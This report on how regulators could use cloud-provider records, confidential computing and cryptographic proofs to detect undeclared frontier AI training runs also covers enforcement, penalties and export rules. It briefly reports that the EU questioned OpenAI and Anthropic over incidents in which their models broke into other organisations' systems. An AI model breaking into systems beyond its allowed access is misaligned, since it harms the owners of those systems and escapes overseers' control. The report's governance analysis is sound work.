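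Providers could also report only that a customer had crossed a threshold, without giving the amount. This works when the customer uses one provider but misses a training run divided among three. A method called secret sharing can add up the three amounts without revealing them. Each provider splits its figure into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends each part to a different office.

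| Provider | Chip-hours (millions) | Part sent to office A | Part sent to office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28.8 | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| Second | 28.8 | 95.0 | −66.2 |
| Third | 28.8 | 40.0 | −11.2 |
| Total | 86.4 | 146.0 | −59.6 |

The offices exchange only their totals, which add up to 86.4 million. Neither learns what any one provider supplied, as long as the random numbers come from a large enough range. With a further calculation, the offices could learn only whether the total exceeded 56 million.

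Secret sharing fails if the two offices collude, and it can't detect a provider that enters a false figure. It also hides each cluster's location, which the regulator needs to avoid double-counting. With so few large customers, an ordinary register with strict access rules would probably be easier to run and audit.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Besides hiding a customer's code and data from the provider, confidential computing can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it has run. On a current Nvidia system the process has five steps:

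1. The processor and accelerators encrypt the customer's code, data and weights with keys that the provider never holds.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if any of the software changes.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer or a regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected.
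5. The accelerators release the keys for the session only if the check succeeds.

The signature gives the verifier evidence that the machine "actually ran the code that the customer wanted to run" (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A regulator could use the same kind of signature to check a claim about training. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the training data, the program and the finished model, and signs all three together. The regulator learns that this data and this program produced this model, without seeing any of them.

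Training programs read data from an ordinary disk in random order, so a dishonest operator could swap records during the run. Chantasantitam and colleagues fingerprint each record as the program reads it, then combine the fingerprints so that their order doesn't affect the result. This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. It slowed training of the small language model GPT-2 on one H100 by about 5.6%, and fine-tuning of models of up to 8 billion parameters by at most 2.3%.

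Asad and Grunseid measured the cost of confidential computing itself by running the same jobs with and without it on eight Nvidia B200s.

| Job | Loss of speed or extra time |
|---|---|
| Inference with well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Inference with standard software settings | 30–40% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The training slowdown comes entirely from encrypting traffic between chips. If the 16-bit figures held at a larger scale, a 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take about three or four days longer and cost an extra $14 million to $18 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer might accept that to keep its weights from a provider that is also a competitor.

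Nobody has shown that the figures hold at that scale. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a chip's memory and the network, so data going to another computer has to take a slower route through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure jobs that used more than one computer. They work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the system was secure.

Confidential computing has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 leaves both its own memory and its links to other H100s unencrypted, while Nvidia's next generation encrypts both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that confidential computing was suitable for small checks on single chips but not for attesting a frontier run. The B200 tests show that the single-chip limit no longer holds, but the conclusion about frontier runs still stands. According to *Verifying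 International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. This is the most relevant practical trial, but it is also a small check.

Physical access is the main known weakness. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations, including those for Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel's response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), says its protections are not meant to stop such attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia's security model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

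Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a trusted data centre. This is reasonable for rented compute, where the provider controls the building. It doesn't work when the developer owns the data centre, which is where a regulator most needs evidence from the hardware. An attestation also covers only the machine that signs it. A developer could honestly attest a small run and carry out a larger one on machines that sign nothing, so the regulator still needs to know how many chips there are.

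### When confidential computing hides too much

When a customer uses confidential computing to protect its secrets, the provider loses some of the evidence that would show the customer was training. The provider can't do detailed profiling or run its own monitoring software inside the protected machine. It may also lose the counters that measure utilisation and have to go back to an assumed figure, which is too rough to show whether the customer with three providers crossed the threshold. Monfared and colleagues add that confidential mode doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how much a chip has been working.

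In confidential mode, the provider can still see the contract, the number of chips, the hours, the volume of encrypted traffic and readings from any power meter outside the machine. It may also be able to read temperature and power through the server's management controller, a separate small computer that looks after the hardware. But Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on readings from Nvidia's standard software, and nobody has published a test of how well it works with only the readings that remain. Asad and Grunseid also found that chips drew less power in confidential mode because they spent more time waiting for encrypted data, so a classifier would probably need new examples.

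Confidential computing also limits what a court order can achieve. Heim and colleagues see it as a way to ensure that governments can't compel providers to hand over sensitive data, since providers wouldn't have the keys. An order for code or data would then have to go to the developer, which may be difficult if the developer is abroad.

Banning confidential computing for large clusters would preserve the telemetry but make weights easier to steal. A better rule would allow it only if the customer also runs a small measuring program inside the protected machine. The program would report a few agreed facts, such as total operations and whether the job updated any weights, and the hardware would attest that nobody had altered the program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the chip itself turns detailed logs into simple claims.

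Where that isn't possible, the same paper suggests that an inspector could read the logs in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision, and take away only what they can remember. The paper does not resolve how to stop a developer from disguising the results of other computing work as training data. Until someone has tested such a program on a large cluster, a provider should at least tell the regulator which of its large customers use confidential mode.

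### Cryptographic proofs about training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince a regulator that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it, and without either of them trusting a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of its weights that prevents it from changing them later. It then writes the calculation as a long list of equations and answers random questions about them, where a false answer would almost certainly contradict another one.

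Checking is quick because of a method called sumcheck. Most of a model's work is adding up products, and sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of questions. A sum of about a billion terms (2^30) takes 30 rounds. But the developer has to work through all the remaining terms in every round, and their number only halves each time. Proofs also use exact arithmetic, often on numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers.

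The times below come from different hardware and methods, so they show only the rough scale. The first two are from Xia, Xu and Wang's survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The third is from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), and the last is from *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026).

| What the developer proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
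| One pass of text through a model | 13 billion | Almost 15 minutes |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| One step of fine-tuning, tied to approved data | Not given | 17–31 seconds |
| A finished model's score on a text the auditor chose | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds, for the main operations only |

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 29-day run would occupy the same chips for about 80 years. Even that figure is optimistic, because these fine-tuning methods change only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that this restriction makes the proving work about ten times smaller than it would be for proofs that cover every weight.

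Liang and colleagues agree that proving every step of training is impractical for large language models, and instead prove how the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't tune the model to pass. The auditor learns the score without seeing the weights. Such a proof could support a safety claim, such as that a model refuses a certain kind of request, and a developer might offer it instead of giving an inspector access. It can't show how much compute went into the model, so it doesn't help a regulator find undeclared runs.

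The developer could instead save copies of the model during training and let an inspector re-run a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, which would take less computation. Xia and colleagues class this as statistical evidence rather than proof. The inspector would need the weights and data, but could perhaps use them inside a confidential machine.

### The main objections

Civil-liberties groups have mostly fought over personal records. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the defendant in *Carpenter* and argued that people don't give up their privacy just because a company holds their data. These groups' best argument against a compute register is that governments find new uses for records they already have. After 2001, a US law allowed secret orders for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the government used it to collect the phone records of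 most Americans until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Defenders of monitoring reply that a compute register would cover only large corporate customers. Judging by the phone programme, that limit will hold only if the statute lists the exact records and sets the cut-off, instead of authorising the collection of whatever is relevant.

Cloud companies fear losing foreign customers' trust. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland", but five years later it was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks. Heim and colleagues take this as a sign that such voluntary norms can guarantee little, and they think technical protection would be more convincing. If a provider can't read its customers' data, customers don't have to rely on its promise not to, though the provider would still have to report who rented its largest clusters.

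Foreign governments object that Washington would learn their companies' plans and could order an American provider to cut those companies off. Allison and Triolo link this worry to the French backlash against the CLOUD Act and to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. They expected US officials to reply that the rules would at first affect only a handful of companies, and that most leading developers in allied countries had already agreed to share details of their training voluntarily. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and a legal duty would remove that choice. Heim and colleagues have a better answer for close allies, which is for the provider to report to the government of the customer's own country. That government would then pass on part of the information under an agreement.

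Security officials want more information, and want it sooner. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the remote access rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Officials can't enforce that without knowing who is renting the chips. Reports can also replace stricter controls. The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but according to Morrison Foerster, it exempts qualifying American-owned customers if the exporter reports the transaction.

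To enforce such a rule, officials need to know where the customer's ultimate parent is based and how much capacity the customer rents, but they don't need its telemetry or the details of its next model. The office that issues customer numbers could check every large customer's parent against the list of restricted countries and give officials the name as soon as it found a match, without waiting for the customer to pass a limit on chip-hours.

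## Investigating reports, checking providers and enforcing the rules

A provider's records may show that a customer has rented enough chips for a covered training run, although the customer has not notified the regulator of one. This doesn't prove a violation, because the customer could be running a chatbot or training several small models. The regulator has to find out quickly how the customer is using the chips, since a large run can finish in a month.

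### From a mismatch to an order

Each more intrusive step should require stronger evidence. The table proposes a sequence of steps. The 21 days for answering an accusation come from EU law, but nothing else in the sequence comes from an existing law.

| Step | Who decides | What the regulator needs | Time limit | How the customer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the provider's record with the developer's notification | Analyst | Nothing; this is routine | 2 working days | Correct its copy of the record |
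| Question the customer | Case officer | A mismatch | 5 working days to answer | Ask a supervisor for more time |
| Request test results or telemetry from the provider | Senior official outside the case team | A specific suspicion, in writing | 7 days | Ask a judge to block the request |
| Inspect the site and its job logs | Judge | Reasonable grounds to suspect an undeclared run | 2 days for the judge to decide | Challenge the scope of the warrant |
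| Pause the work | Head of the regulator, then a judge within 72 hours | A probable violation, and serious harm likely before a full hearing | 14 days, unless a judge extends it | Hearing within 7 days |
| Fine the customer or end its service | Court | A probable violation for a fine; clear and convincing evidence to end service | At least 21 days to answer | Appeal to a higher court |

The customer's answer should settle most cases. Heim and colleagues would let the provider ask the questions, much as a bank asks a client about an odd payment, and refer the case to the regulator if the answers don't fit the evidence. When the provider competes with the customer, the regulator should ask instead. A false answer should itself be a violation, so that lying is risky even if the regulator can't yet disprove the answer.

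American regulators usually need a warrant to enter a business without its consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspectors but let them get a warrant by showing that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan. A compute regulator could probably get warrants for random inspections on the same basis.

Ordering a full pause is rarely the best first step. Heim and colleagues list milder measures, such as reducing the number of chips the customer can use or stopping only the suspicious job. The regulator could also let the training continue but forbid the developer to release the model or copy its weights elsewhere. That would prevent much of the likely harm with little disruption, though the regulator would be relying on a developer it already suspects. Congress would have to create most of these powers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues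 found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a training run because someone might later misuse the model.

The EU has the nearest working example. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, says that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers ranging from requesting documents to requiring corrective measures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including to the infrastructure that hosts it, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

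These rules bind model developers but not cloud providers, and they are slow for monitoring training. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, by which time a 30-day run would be more than two thirds complete. In an emergency the Commission can act sooner, on a prima facie finding that the evidence looks sufficient before the developer has replied. The *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected that the draft provision gave developers no right to be heard. The Commission kept the power in the final text. A hearing within seven days of the order would meet most of the objection without delaying urgent action.

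The European Commission can show unredacted evidence to a company's outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not pass it on to the company. This safeguard would suit compute cases particularly well because much of the evidence would come from a cloud provider that may compete with the accused developer, so both companies would have secrets in the file.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It had judged the documents the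 companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. A compute law should avoid such disputes by letting the regulator ask about any cluster above the size limit, even if no one has yet established that the customer trained a covered model.

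In the US, the regulator may not be able to impose fines itself. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A developer would probably claim the same right, so in the table, a court imposes the fines.

### Checking the provider's own records

The whole procedure depends on providers' records, which can also be false or incomplete. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks on providers, a registry of chip sales and perhaps a licence for large providers, like those for operators of critical infrastructure. Losing its licence would harm a provider much more than a fine would.

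Auditors can start with a provider's financial records. A provider that leaves a $173 million contract off the register will still have invoices, bank receipts and revenue in its accounts. To hide the contract completely, it would have to deceive its financial auditors as well as the regulator.

Chip sales records can reveal hardware that a provider hasn't registered. Suppose manufacturers delivered 60,000 H100s to a provider whose registered clusters contain 48,000. The other 12,000 might be at small sites, in storage or already resold, but if they are in one place, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run within nine months. The regulator should ask for their serial numbers and locations, and inspect a sample.

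Electricity use gives a rougher check. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them under heavy load need about 70 megawatts. If the site's bills show an average of 100 megawatts, the difference is enough to run more than 21,000 extra chips, though other equipment may explain it. The regulator also has to know which chip models are on site, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

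Random inspections deter a provider more strongly the more records it falsifies. If inspectors visit 20 of 200 registered clusters each year, a provider that falsifies the record for one cluster has a 10% chance of having that cluster inspected. If it falsifies records for five, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is about 41%. The inspectors would count the chips and check them against purchase records and job logs.

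Employees may know about a deception that leaves no trace in these records. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI developers, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. A compute regime would have to protect cloud providers' staff and contractors too, because they maintain the records. It could also pay whistleblowers, as Egan and Heim suggest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

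When the developer owns the data centre, some of these checks lose their value.

| Check | What it can reveal | Does it work when the developer owns the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of clusters | Sites that appear in other records but not in the register | Yes |
| Audit of invoices and payments | Missing customers or contracts | No, because the company doesn't bill itself |
| Random inspection | Missing chips and inconsistent job logs | Yes, and it becomes the main check |
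| Chip sales | Chips that nobody registered | Yes, unless another firm bought them |
| Electricity use | A site larger than its owner declared | Partly, because it can't separate one job from another |
| Staff reports | Deliberate deception | Yes |

Heim and colleagues think a provider and a developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest whistleblower schemes for these cases. In the longer term, they would consider making the firm's operating licence or access to advanced chips depend on its compliance.

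### Penalties and protection for honest reports

A fine deters a developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If a developer expects to gain $50 million by hiding a training run, and the regulator detects half of hidden runs, the fine has to exceed $100 million.

The table compares existing and proposed penalties with the $432 million cost of renting 100,000 chips for 90 days in the earlier example. The penalties apply to different offences, so the comparison shows only their scale.

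| Penalty | Amount in this example | Share of the rent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Schatz-Warner bill: up to $250,000 per violation per day | $22.5 million for one violation lasting 90 days | 5% |
| EU AI Act minimum ceiling: €15 million | About $17 million | 4% |
| EU AI Act: up to 3% of worldwide turnover, for a firm with $20 billion | $600 million | 139% |
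| US export controls: up to twice the value of the transaction | $864 million | 200% |

Mills reports that the bill in the second row, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, would also create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The EU's maximum fine is the higher of its two figures and, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 101*, also applies to a developer that doesn't properly supply requested information. This maximum is severe for a large company but weak for a start-up that has raised a lot of money and sold nothing.

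The export-control formula is the best way to set fines for hidden training runs, because the maximum fine rises with the size of the run even if the developer has no revenue. If the developer used its own data centre, the regulator could base the calculation on the market rent for the same chips. Fines still have little effect on a shell company with no assets, so a court should also be able to ban its owners from renting large clusters.

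Penalties on providers need more care. Suppose a provider faces a $10 million fine for every hidden run it fails to report, and each report takes ten hours at $118 an hour, or $1,180. The provider would save money by reporting any customer with more than about a one in 8,500 chance of hiding a run, so in practice it would report everyone. The law should therefore fine providers for false, late or missing records, but not for failing to recognise a disguised run.

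Providers should be protected from customers' lawsuits, as banks are, when they file a required record or obey an order to suspend service. A provider should lose this protection if it knew the information was false. Otherwise, it could harm a competitor with an invented report and face no consequences.

### What it costs to stop a run by mistake

A paused customer usually still owes rent. At $2 per H100-hour, the price assumed in the earlier examples, idle clusters cost the following amounts.

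| Chips | One day | 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $240,000 | $3.4 million |
| 40,000 | $1.9 million | $26.9 million |
| 100,000 | $4.8 million | $67.2 million |

Rental prices vary with contract length and demand for chips. Each additional dollar per chip-hour adds $2.4 million a day to the cost of idling 100,000 chips.

The rent is only a rough measure of the harm. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so they should lose no more than a few hours of work in a pause, and they may be able to use the chips for something else in the meantime. But a developer racing a competitor could lose much more than the rent if its product arrives two weeks late.

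These costs are too high to justify pausing work on an alarm alone. In the earlier example, a classifier screened the 200 largest jobs and raised ten alarms, six of them false. If each flagged customer rented 40,000 chips, pausing all ten for two weeks would cost the six innocent ones a total of $161 million in rent, while questioning them would cost very little.

The law should also specify who pays when a pause turns out to be a mistake. Compensation equal to the rent would be fair to the customer and discourage careless orders, but it could make a small regulator afraid to act. Paying the compensation from a general government fund would reduce that risk.

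### How many people a regulator needs

Even for the EU, published staff numbers differ because they count different groups. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 in July. According to Politis, the two units responsible for compliance and advanced-model risks together had 71 people and expected about 40 more positions in 2027. A panel of 60 outside experts supports them.

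Critics consider this too few. A report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Recruitment is a constraint as well as money. An earlier article, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, reported that the office had recruited strong researchers but had not yet hired a head of safety or a lead scientific adviser. The office has since filled the adviser's post.

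The number of staff the regulator needs is better estimated from the work of checking cloud records than from the size of the Bureau of Industry and Security or the UK AI Security Institute, whose jobs are quite different. The Bureau had roughly 600 staff in 2024, but they administered export controls on everything from machine tools to chips. The Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, most of them researching and testing models.

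The estimate below assumes 200 large customers, 200 registered clusters and 1,600 working hours a year for each employee.

| Work | Yearly load | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers and match records | 200 customers, 40 hours each | 5 |
| Ask questions about mismatches | 60 cases, 40 hours each | 2 |
| Investigate in detail | 16 cases, 600 hours each | 6 |
| Audit and inspect providers | 20 sites, 400 hours each | 5 |
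| Inspect Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which own their data centres | Three inspectors each | 9 |
| Legal work, security and management | – | 15 |
| Total | | 42 |

The workloads are guesses, and doubling them all would raise the staff to 84. Even so, the result is close to the size of the two European units, and the regulator in this estimate doesn't test models. At $118 an hour, 42 people would cost about $8 million a year, less than two days' rent for 100,000 chips.

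Engineers who can read a scheduler log and recognise a disguised training run would be the hardest to hire, because AI companies need the same people and can pay them far more. The regulator would also need forensic accountants, data-centre technicians, lawyers, and security staff to protect the register.

Staff also need some independence from politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre was supposed to be independent. A government that can pause training runs could use that power against a company it dislikes. Requiring a judge to approve any pause within 72 hours limits that risk more reliably than a promise of independence.

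### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

The White House has arranged for outside auditors to examine frontier AI companies, but their announced task doesn't include compute. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to form internal safety teams and publish a plan for technical controls by that date. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

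The deadlines implement an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The announced controls concern models' behaviour, such as gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could examine training logs as part of that work, but the announcement does not require the auditor to add up compute or look for undeclared runs.

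The commitments are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, have not signed it. An auditor comparing a developer's logs with its provider's records would therefore need cooperation from companies outside the accord.

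European rules are stricter about who can do this kind of work. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the European Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The American companies hire their own auditors. The auditors' contracts could still be useful for monitoring if the White House added the task of certifying a quarterly list of each company's largest jobs.

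### An undeclared run, from contract to fine

In this hypothetical case, a developer rents 40,000 chips from one provider for 90 days, starting on 1 February, at a cost of about $173 million. The chips are the same as those in the earlier examples. The regime requires developers to notify the regulator before starting any training run planned to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
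| 4 January | The provider files the contract, which allows 86.4 million chip-hours | The regulator starts its routine comparison |
| 6 January | The total is above the 56 million limit, and the developer has filed no notification | The regulator obtains the developer's name and sends questions |
| 13 January | The developer answers that it will run a customer-service chatbot | The case stays open, and the chips arrive on time |
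| 22 February | Three weeks of readings are available, and there is still no notification | A senior official requests a classifier result and a summary of network traffic; the developer receives notice |
| 1 March | The classifier labels 80% of the periods as training, and almost no data leaves the cluster | The regulator sends more questions |
| 8 March | The developer now says it is training several small models | The regulator applies for a warrant |
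| 12 March | Inspectors find one job that has used 38,000 chips since 1 February; its original settings specify 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP | The regulator forbids the developer to release the model or move its weights, but lets training continue |
| 19 March | The developer tells a judge that the order prevents routine backups | The judge upholds the order but permits backups at the same provider |
| 20 March | The developer files its notification and security plan | The restriction on the weights remains while the regulator reviews them |
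| 20 May | The regulator sends the developer its findings | The developer has 21 days to answer |
| 10 June | The developer claims that it enlarged the run after starting, which the original settings contradict | The regulator prepares to sue |
| 1 July | – | The developer settles for $86 million, half the rent |

The alarm on 1 March was strong evidence, but the regulator was right not to pause the work. If the developer had been innocent, a pause would have cost it about $21 million over the 11 days before the inspection. The job log was much better evidence, because it identified a single job and recorded the planned size. By 12 March the run had used about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would not have crossed the threshold until around 18 April, so the regulator could still require the safeguards before the model was finished.

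The provider owes no fine, because it filed an accurate record and returned the test results on time. It also has a legal defence if the developer sues it for handing over the results.

The regime could have failed on 22 February, when the developer learned that the regulator had asked for the test. Training was about a quarter complete. To continue elsewhere, the developer would have needed to copy the weights and the other numbers that the training program keeps. For a model with a trillion parameters, these total roughly 14 terabytes, which takes about 20 minutes to copy over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The developer could then have finished the run with a provider abroad that files no reports, and the inspectors would have found an empty cluster.

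A judge can delay the notice if the customer is likely to destroy evidence, but on 22 February the regulator had only a mismatch and an unverified claim about a chatbot, so many judges would refuse. The regulator could instead ask the provider to limit the speed of the cluster's outgoing link until the test results arrive. At a twentieth of the speed, the copy would take more than six hours, long enough for the provider to notice and alert the regulator. The limit would have to leave enough capacity for a real chatbot to answer its users.

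The developer could also have avoided the investigation by renting through three shell companies whose common owner was hidden. Each contract, for 13,300 chips over the same 90 days, would have allowed 28.7 million chip-hours, about half the limit at which the regulator asks for a name.

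## Covering data centres in other countries

A developer that learns it is under investigation can copy a partly trained model abroad in minutes and finish the run with a provider that files no reports. How well a national regime works therefore depends partly on what other countries require and on how much influence its own government has over data centres abroad. The United States has the most influence, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. Until November 2026, though, its export rules covered where the chips went and who owned them, but hardly addressed who used them over the internet.

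### Why renting was not an export

American export controls apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad, or passes them on to someone else there. A Malaysian company that keeps its chips in Malaysia and lets a Chinese customer use them remotely does neither. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau took a similar view of foreigners using controlled software on American servers, as long as they couldn't download it.

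Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The Trump administration created some doubt about this requirement when it withdrew a later rule, but the Bureau settled the matter in May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, but the subsidiary could generally rent the same chips from a Singaporean owner without a licence.

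Press reports show that Chinese companies used this opening, but not how often. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there through a Malaysian company with local directors, and the engineers used the servers to train a model on the data they had brought. If each server held eight H100s, the 2,400 chips could have completed about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, at the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples. A provider watching its network for large transfers from China would have missed the training data because the engineers carried it in on the drives. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

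### Megaspeed and the delay in enforcement

The allegations against Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, involve far more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China. Sending them to China without a licence was already illegal, but renting them to Chinese customers from a site elsewhere in Asia generally was not. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days.

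Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, and the company says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, in *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), an open request to the Commerce Secretary for an investigation.

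Commerce had already been investigating since 2024, and investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company together with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

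*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped investigating Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026), a timeline compiled mostly from press reports, adds that the investigators declined to meet the lawyer and that Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Most of this comes from unnamed officials, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyer caused the pause. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

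Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, the State Department, the War Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz (2026), *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Ten days later Commerce listed Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips but did not say that they had done so (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*). By 1 December nobody had announced charges. Investigations in both countries continue, according to Liang (2026), *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

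In the roughly 17 months between the site visit and the listing, 50,000 chips could have completed about nine runs of 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's refusal to sell, and later the listing, restricted what Megaspeed could buy but did not stop it from using chips it already had. Prosecutors often have good reasons to ask other officials to wait, since a parallel inquiry can alert a suspect. A monitoring law could still set a deadline by which prosecutors must either act or let the regulator continue.

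### The remote access rule

The Bureau had been preparing a rule on rented compute for some time, and published it as the remote access rule on 19 November 2026, four days before it listed Megaspeed. As an interim final rule, it takes effect immediately, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The rule places a new condition on the chips, without making renting an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case and may approve some.

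A Chinese company can't avoid the test by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the test also covers any customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. But because the test is based on headquarters rather than ownership, a start-up that had really moved from Beijing to Singapore might not be covered, even if most of its investors were Chinese. The Bureau's due-diligence requirement is broader, since data centres and chip exporters have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

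"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as in the 2024 proposal on customer identification, so a supplier that never asks who owns its customer is taking a risk. But a supplier that checks properly and is deceived by a well-hidden parent company probably has no knowledge and needs no licence.

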